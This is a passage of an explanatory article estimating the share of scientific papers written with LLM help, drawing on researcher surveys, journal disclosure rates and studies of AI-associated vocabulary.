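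Even a perfect survey would only measure the share of researchers who use LLMs, and converting that into a share of papers requires further assumptions. A paper usually has several authors, and it is LLM-assisted if any of them used an LLM on it. If 28% of researchers edit with an LLM and three researchers work independently on the text of each paper, 63% of papers are LLM-assisted. But researchers who use LLMs may not use them for every paper. If 71% of researchers use LLMs, each for half of their papers, and only one author writes each paper, 36% of papers are LLM-assisted.

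Productive authors also have more weight in a count of papers than in a count of people. Liang and colleagues found slightly more LLM-modified text in abstracts by first authors who had posted at least three computer science preprints in a year (22.9% of sentences) than in abstracts by other first authors (20.0%).

Surveys therefore support a high figure, but not 77% or 89% specifically. They also make the lowest estimates hard to believe as measures of all LLM assistance. If 71% of researchers used LLMs for writing in 2025 but only 12% of papers were LLM-assisted, those researchers would have had to write about five out of six of their papers without an LLM, even if every paper had only one author.

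### What authors disclose

The share of papers that acknowledge using an LLM gives a minimum for LLM use, which is tiny for most journals. Gray found such statements in 1,551 of about 2.6 million articles from 2024 in the Web of Science database, or 0.06%. In the analysis of 75,000 papers mentioned at the start, led by Yi Bu of Peking University, the share was 0.1%, according to Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026).

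The team also examined the policies of 5,000 journals, of which 70% had rules on AI, mostly requiring disclosure. AI use was no lower in journals with such rules than in those without. Many authors may be following the rules, because journals commonly exempt copyediting, as Gray notes. That exemption doesn't cover the six entirely AI-generated papers in Richard She's sample, none of which disclosed AI use even though the journals required it.

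Scientists say they disclose LLM use more often than their papers suggest. According to Gray, respondents to the *Nature* survey said they had not disclosed about half of their LLM use. If they had disclosed the other half in their papers, far more than one paper in a thousand would include a disclosure statement. Some may have disclosed it to the editor on a submission form instead.

Authors also seem to disclose LLM use selectively. In an earlier study that Gray cites, about 80% of disclosures were for proofreading and editing and 3.5% were for generating text. In the *Nature* survey, 28% of researchers had used an LLM for editing and 8% for a first draft, a much smaller difference. The journal editor who blogs as telescoper has also found that authors who declare LLM use understate its extent.

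In Abrishami's analysis for Epoch AI, 17% of biology preprints acknowledge an LLM. This is far above the rates for journals, and almost as many as acknowledge specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Some of these acknowledgements may be for uses other than writing, such as programming. If 89% of the preprints were LLM-assisted, at most about one in five of those acknowledged it.

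Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* shows that the share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Such a fast rise probably reflects a new willingness to mention AI as well as more use of it, so disclosure rates are a poor guide to trends in LLM use for writing.

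Papers that disclose AI use also allow a direct check on marker words. *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of articles in one ophthalmology journal, found that AI-associated words were more frequent in the Discussions of articles that disclosed AI writing assistance than in those of articles that didn't. It found no detectable difference for ordinary academic words. The comparison probably understates the effect of LLMs, since some authors who disclosed nothing will have used one.
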